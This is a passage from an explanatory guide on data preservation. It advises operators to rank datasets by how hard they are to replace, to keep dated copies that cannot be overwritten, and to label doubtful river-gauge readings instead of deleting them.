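| Web pages saved before late 2022 | No | Yes for popular pages, often not for others | No | High for pages that only one archive holds |

The operator should check the answers instead of assuming them. A fire can destroy both copies of a dataset if they are in the same room, as the Daejeon audit found, and an intruder with an administrator's password can delete both if they are under that administrator's account. Data can also move up the list. The images behind LAION-400M were easy to download again at first, but became irreplaceable when their websites changed, and nobody had saved the original files. The operator therefore has to repeat the ranking, particularly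 when a source announces that it will close.

The operator should start with the high-priority datasets that have only one copy and would do serious harm if wrong. Each needs a dated copy that nobody can overwrite and, where possible, an independent measurement. A second gauge on the river would have been more useful than any number of backups made after the intrusion, because it could have revealed false readings that had already spread to every copy.

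Once such a dataset is corrupted, deleting the doubtful records can make the loss worse. With the second gauge, about 3 of the flagged river readings are genuine, and they may come from the cloudbursts that a flood engineer most needs to know about. As with corrections to a clean copy, the operator should leave each original reading in place, add a signed and dated label that explains the doubt, and put any estimate in a separate column.

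People can then treat the doubtful readings differently depending on their purpose. Suppose the highest reading, 4.8 metres, is doubtful and the next highest, 3.9 metres, is sound. Someone calculating the average level can leave out the doubtful reading and check whether the result changes. An engineer designing a bridge may prefer to build for 4.8 metres, accepting the extra cost to reduce the risk of the bridge being washed away. If a dated photograph of the flood turns up years later, the operator can check the reading against it and update the label.
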